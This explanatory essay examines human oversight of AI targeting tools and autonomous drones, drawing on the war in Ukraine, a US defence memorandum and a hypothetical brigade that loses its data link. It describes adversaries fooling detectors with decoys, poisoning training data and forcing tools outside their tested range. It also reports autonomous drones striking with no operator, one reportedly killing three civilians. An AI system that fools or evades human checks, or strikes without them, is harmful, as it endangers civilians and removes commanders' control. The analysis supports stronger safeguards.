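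Deception makes explainability less useful. A good plywood decoy looks like a real launcher in the newest enlarged image, so an officer who carefully checks the evidence may find that it supports the mistake. A second kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, helps because plywood gives off no engine heat. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) shows that decoys are already part of the Ukrainian debate about countering AI-guided drones. If an enemy poisons the training data, traceability becomes less useful too. The brigade's records may show exactly which data produced version 4.2, but nobody can return to a clean version without knowing when the corruption began.

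An enemy can also make test results less useful by forcing a tool to operate outside its operational design domain. Suppose ground fire forces the brigade's drones up to 4,000 metres, but the detector was tested only up to 3,000. The detector still produces a list, but the test results no longer show how far officers can rely on it.

Exhaustion makes human oversight harder to sustain. In the brigade's trial, one officer works for ten hours, but a battle can last for days. As officers drop out, more entries will expire unread. The safeguard is designed to work this way, but it also removes real launchers from the list, so the commander will want to raise the cap.

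Tired officers also have a reason to defer to the software. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that superiors will hold an operator personally responsible for an override that goes wrong, whereas an operator who follows bad advice can blame the AI.

### The argument from speed

In his January 2026 memorandum to the Department of War, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and told them to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The memorandum applies to command and control because one of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support.

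Hegseth argues that military AI is a race won by the side that learns and updates faster. Soldiers' deaths caused by a tool's late arrival matter as much as civilian deaths caused by its errors, and a buyer who counts only the civilian deaths will always choose delay. But Hegseth did not estimate either risk or define "imperfect alignment", which could describe a chatbot that writes clumsy summaries or a detector that lists ambulances as targets.

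Ukraine offers more concrete support for his argument. Its forces needed cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery, and Russian jamming gave them a reason to buy drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. Goussac and Boulanin report that an adversary's countermeasures can erase an advantage in AI within months. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Ukraine's military expects to need to innovate even faster in 2027.

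As an invented example, suppose the enemy needs 120 days to counter a new detector and starts when testing begins, perhaps because another unit already uses the detector. The brigade would get 30 days of full benefit if testing and approval took 90 days, and 90 days if they took 30. A test that slightly improves the detector could therefore leave the force worse off by delaying its use.

Ukraine set up Brave1 in April 2023 to connect military units with developers and speed up testing in the field. Units can buy directly from its online marketplace. The Ministry of Digital Transformation has said it does not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence, because innovation has to be rapid. A unit that buys directly can tell a developer within days that a drone fails in fog, but it is badly placed to run 3,000 trials. Direct buying therefore works best if someone else has already done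 the slow checks once for all units.

Fear that adversaries will not hold back adds to the pressure. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, told NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that Russian systems can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days. He argued that if Ukraine refuses to use AI for decisions in its own defence, it will lose, and nobody there will then be able to debate the ethics of AI. Azhnyuk sells autonomous drones, but the danger to his country is real. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who dismisses the human in the loop as an illusion, similarly predicted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that states facing an existential threat will use whatever means they have.

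Ukraine's practice is more restrained than this argument implies. The defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media, although the country has no official framework for autonomous weapons. Ukraine also keeps operators connected despite jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag, so it does not suit every mission, but its spread shows that forces can respond to jamming without handing the decision to software.

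The technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention may not be ready yet. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at CSIS, said that this autonomy still falls short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

The argument from speed is also stronger for some tasks than for others. Microseconds can matter when a machine intercepts a missile, but saving two seconds would not help a brigade staff choose which parked vehicles to shell, though saving two minutes might.

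### The case for keeping the requirements

Faster systems can multiply errors, because speed raises the number of decisions and also leaves less time to check each one:

wrongful approvals per hour = entries per hour × share that are wrong × share of errors that officers miss

Suppose officers review 40 entries an hour, 5 percent are wrong, and they miss a tenth of the errors. They will approve one wrong entry every five hours. If the load grows to 400 entries an hour and the hurried officers miss 40 percent of the errors, they will approve eight wrong entries an hour. The headquarters then works ten times as fast but approves 40 times as many wrong entries an hour, even though the software is no less accurate.

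Faster detection may also save less time than it seems to. Amoroso and colleagues examine the hope that AI will detect a nuclear launch sooner and so give leaders longer to think. Staff must check the AI's warning by other means, because accuracy figures cannot show whether a particular warning is one of the rare false ones, and an opaque system gives little help in finding out. If the software saves four minutes but its warning takes six minutes longer to check than one from an older sensor, leaders lose two minutes. Likewise, a tool that finds a launcher three minutes sooner helps the brigade only if an officer can confirm the find in less than three additional minutes.

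An AI system is also easier to deceive when no one checks its output. AI sometimes misreads images that people read correctly, which is why Amoroso and colleagues want people to act as a fail-safe. A disguise then has to deceive both the software and the officer. Without the officer, the enemy needs to find only one weakness in the software, and every copy of the model shares it, whereas deceiving one analyst does not deceive the analyst in the next brigade. Automation bias weakens the protection that review provides, and the protection disappears if officers approve whatever the tool suggests.

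The law makes no exception for speed. The duty to take feasible precautions requires less of a crew under fire, but the crew must still do what it can. A commander who created the time pressure will struggle to use it as an excuse. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel's use of AI in Gaza, as +972 Magazine's sources described it, violated the duty of precaution. The Israeli military disputes those accounts.

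They also argue from the reported error rate of about 10 percent that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of hitting people it may not lawfully target. This argument goes too far if it rests on the rate alone, since any method used thousands of times will produce some errors. Their stronger point is that commanders reportedly rewarded output and left officers too little time to examine each target.

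Two reported strikes show what can happen when nobody is watching. The engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that ten Ukrainian drones attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago with no link to an operator. People had to fly other drones to the site to learn that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media notes that his statements are the only evidence for the strike. In the other case, Ukrainian investigators say that a Russian Molniya drone without a radio antenna chose its own final target at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* relays this account from The New York Times. If it is accurate, nobody could have called the drone off, even if they had noticed the mistake early.

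Neither case involves decision support or gives an error rate, but both show that removing the operator also removes the easiest way to learn what a system has done. A force also needs that information to update its software faster than the enemy can adapt.

### Control exercised in advance

If people cannot supervise a system during an attack, they may be able to control it through decisions they made earlier. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

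The commanders responsible would first work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Simulations would slow down software that acts in milliseconds so that people could think through each decision, and speed up a months-long undersea patrol to keep their attention. For a swarm, planners would study the results of many simulated runs. With expert advice and no time pressure, the commanders would then write a directive authorising specific future actions, and would be accountable for that choice. The proposal leaves each directive's legal and operational limits to the people who write it.

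Deciding in advance when to fire should work well where the possible events are few and easy to recognise. A ship's crew can decide to fire at any object approaching at three times the speed of sound, because no fishing boat or airliner moves that fast. Deciding in advance works badly in a village, where a school bus may take the place of a troop lorry within an hour.

The medical comparison is also weak in two ways. A patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a commander's directive puts at risk other people who never agreed to it. A doctor can also interpret a directive that doesn't fit the situation, or ask the family, but software will apply the condition as written. A directive for the brigade should therefore specify what the tool does when the situation is unclear. Stopping is usually safest.

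In *The End of the Loop*, the American military lawyer DiNapoli (2026) puts less weight on the moment of attack. He proposes that the Department of Defense drop the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting, secured by different means at different stages of development and use. He points out that a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance. The phrase "in the loop" also sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement. In 2024 Craig Martell, the department's AI chief, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

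DiNapoli's approach suits procurement because it covers earlier choices, such as who set the detector's threshold and who approved its training data. Those choices remain in effect under jamming. But an engineer who sets a threshold months in advance cannot know who will be standing beside a lorry when the tool detects it. If each stage counts as a share of control, people at every stage may also assume that somebody at another stage will catch the error. A buyer can prevent this by specifying which checks must happen after the tool has found a particular target, and by refusing to accept earlier work as a substitute.

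The time between the last human decision and the effect is a useful guide to the limits of advance control. NPR watched a test of the Lupynis drone, whose pilot picks a target and lets go of the control stick, after which onboard software can fly the last 500 metres. At 100 km/h, that takes 18 seconds, and the scene can change only a little in that time. An expert consulted by UNN warned that if a drone flies 200 kilometres alone, an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. At the same speed, that flight would take two hours. Both drones resist jamming, but the pilot's decision is badly out of date by the end of the longer flight.

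A third approach is to scale requirements to risk. The brigade could let the tool redirect a drone without approval, accept one officer's approval to strike a lone gun in an empty field, and require two people's approval and a fresh image for any target in a village. Tired officers could then concentrate on cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Amoroso and colleagues similarly propose that systems slow down high-stakes decisions.

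Scaling fails when the most dangerous decisions are also the most urgent, as in nuclear warning. It also depends on ratings that may be wrong. The apparently empty field may contain a farm missing from the map, and a staff under pressure has a reason to rate a strike as low risk. The brigade should set the categories before the battle and let officers raise a rating at any time, but allow only the commander to lower one.

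### The brigade loses its link

At 14:00, jamming cuts the brigade's drone video and its data link to a forward battalion. Voice radio works for a few minutes at a time. The tool's list contains a launcher last seen moving through the village at 13:52 and a howitzer last seen dug into a field at 13:50. The headquarters can respond in four ways, each of which requires something that must be bought before the jamming starts.

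| Response | What the brigade must have required at purchase |
|---|---|
| Halt nominations | An alarm when a feed fails, and a stop that works without the supplier's servers |
| Return to manual work | Maps and reports that staff can use without the tool, a separate way to receive them, and regular practice |
| Pass authority to the battalion commander | A tested copy for portable hardware, an offline list of protected sites, and a log that can merge with the headquarters' log |
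| Continue within preset limits | Limits enforced by the software, a timer that ends the authority, and tests with each feed missing |

Halting prevents strikes based on old images, but the launcher may fire on the brigade or a town while nobody is looking for it. An enemy who knows that jamming stops the list also has a reason to jam more often. Halting is still the best default, because the other responses require preparation that a unit may not have done. Without a chosen default, the tool might leave the 13:52 entry on the screen as though it were current.

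Returning to manual work helps less here than it would after a software failure, because the software still works but has no video, and analysts would have none either. They can still use scouts' reports and the brief periods of radio contact, which may be enough for the howitzer, since a dug-in gun rarely moves in 20 minutes. They will probably find nothing useful on the launcher. If the brigade wants a fallback for lost links, it has to buy another source of information, such as fibre-optic drones, as well as train its analysts.

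Passing authority to the battalion commander puts the decision closer to the evidence. If the battalion has a fibre-optic drone, its officers may be able to see the launcher when nobody at headquarters can. But the battalion may have no lawyer, and it may not know that the brigade agreed an hour ago to let a convoy of patients through the village. The brigade commander therefore needs to write the delegation before the battle, specify the area and end time, and send out any new restriction immediately. If the brigade cannot confirm that the battalion received the message about the convoy, the delegation should exclude the village.

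Records may also conflict when the link returns. Both headquarters may have approved the same vehicle, or the battalion may have rejected a crane lorry that is still on the brigade's list. The merged log should keep the rejection. The supplier must test this, because software that has worked offline for three hours may overwrite one record with the other when it reconnects.

Continuing within preset limits means that the tool keeps listing vehicles from whatever sensors still work, and the battery commander may fire on entries that meet conditions the brigade commander has already signed. This could be reasonable for the howitzer if, for example, the conditions require a dug-in gun in a named field, no building within 500 metres, and evidence less than 30 minutes old. It would be reckless for the launcher, which has probably moved since it was detected. The time limit therefore has to differ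 by type of target, and should perhaps be two minutes for a moving vehicle.

The brigade could combine these responses. Its tool would immediately stop nominating moving vehicles and show the age of the evidence for every remaining entry. The battalion would take over its own sector until 18:00, and the battery could fire on fixed guns that met the signed conditions. This plan keeps a person in every decision to fire, but it would let some launchers escape. The commander should accept that openly when signing the plan, because a frustrated shift might otherwise improvise something worse.

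### What trials could settle

Much of the dispute is factual. Those who oppose strict requirements on grounds of speed assume that review makes many strikes arrive too late, and those who want strict requirements assume that it catches many errors. An army can measure both. It could run 40 exercises with real jammers, ten for each of the four responses, and cut the link without telling the officers when. Evaluators would hide launchers, decoys and civilian vehicles in the area, then count the launchers that escaped, the civilian vehicles that officers wrongly approved, and the cancelled orders that never reached the battery. Officers should do some of the exercises on their third day without proper sleep.

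Such a trial would be expensive and still imprecise. With 20 civilian vehicles in each exercise, evaluators would have 200 for each response. Even if officers wrongly approved none of them, the true rate of wrongful approval could be about 1.5 percent, and possibly higher because vehicles in the same exercise share the same officers and weather. Evaluators could therefore detect only a large difference between the responses.

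Whether adversaries will keep human checks is also a factual question, but exercises cannot answer it. Intelligence on what Russia or China has fielded would help. Tests of captured systems would too, because an enemy gains less from removing human checks if a sheet of plywood can fool its software. Azhnyuk's argument assumes that the faster side also hits the right targets.

Other disagreements concern acceptable risk. Suppose passing authority to the battalion destroys eight of ten launchers and hits one bus, while halting destroys two launchers and hits no buses. The trial can measure those results, but not how many bus passengers a commander may put at risk to protect a town from six launchers. Some objections do not depend on the results. *Meaningful Human Command* notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that apply force to people, and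 a lower error rate would not satisfy everyone who shares that view.

The Pentagon is about to collect more evidence of this kind. The leaders of Project Agincourt, its programme for autonomous warfare, wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems it expands and which it cuts, MeriTalk reports. The command that will grow out of the project is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Wrongful approvals are hard to measure in combat, but the organisers of exercises can choose to count them. If they score only destroyed targets and time to strike, the system with the fewest checks will tend to score best.
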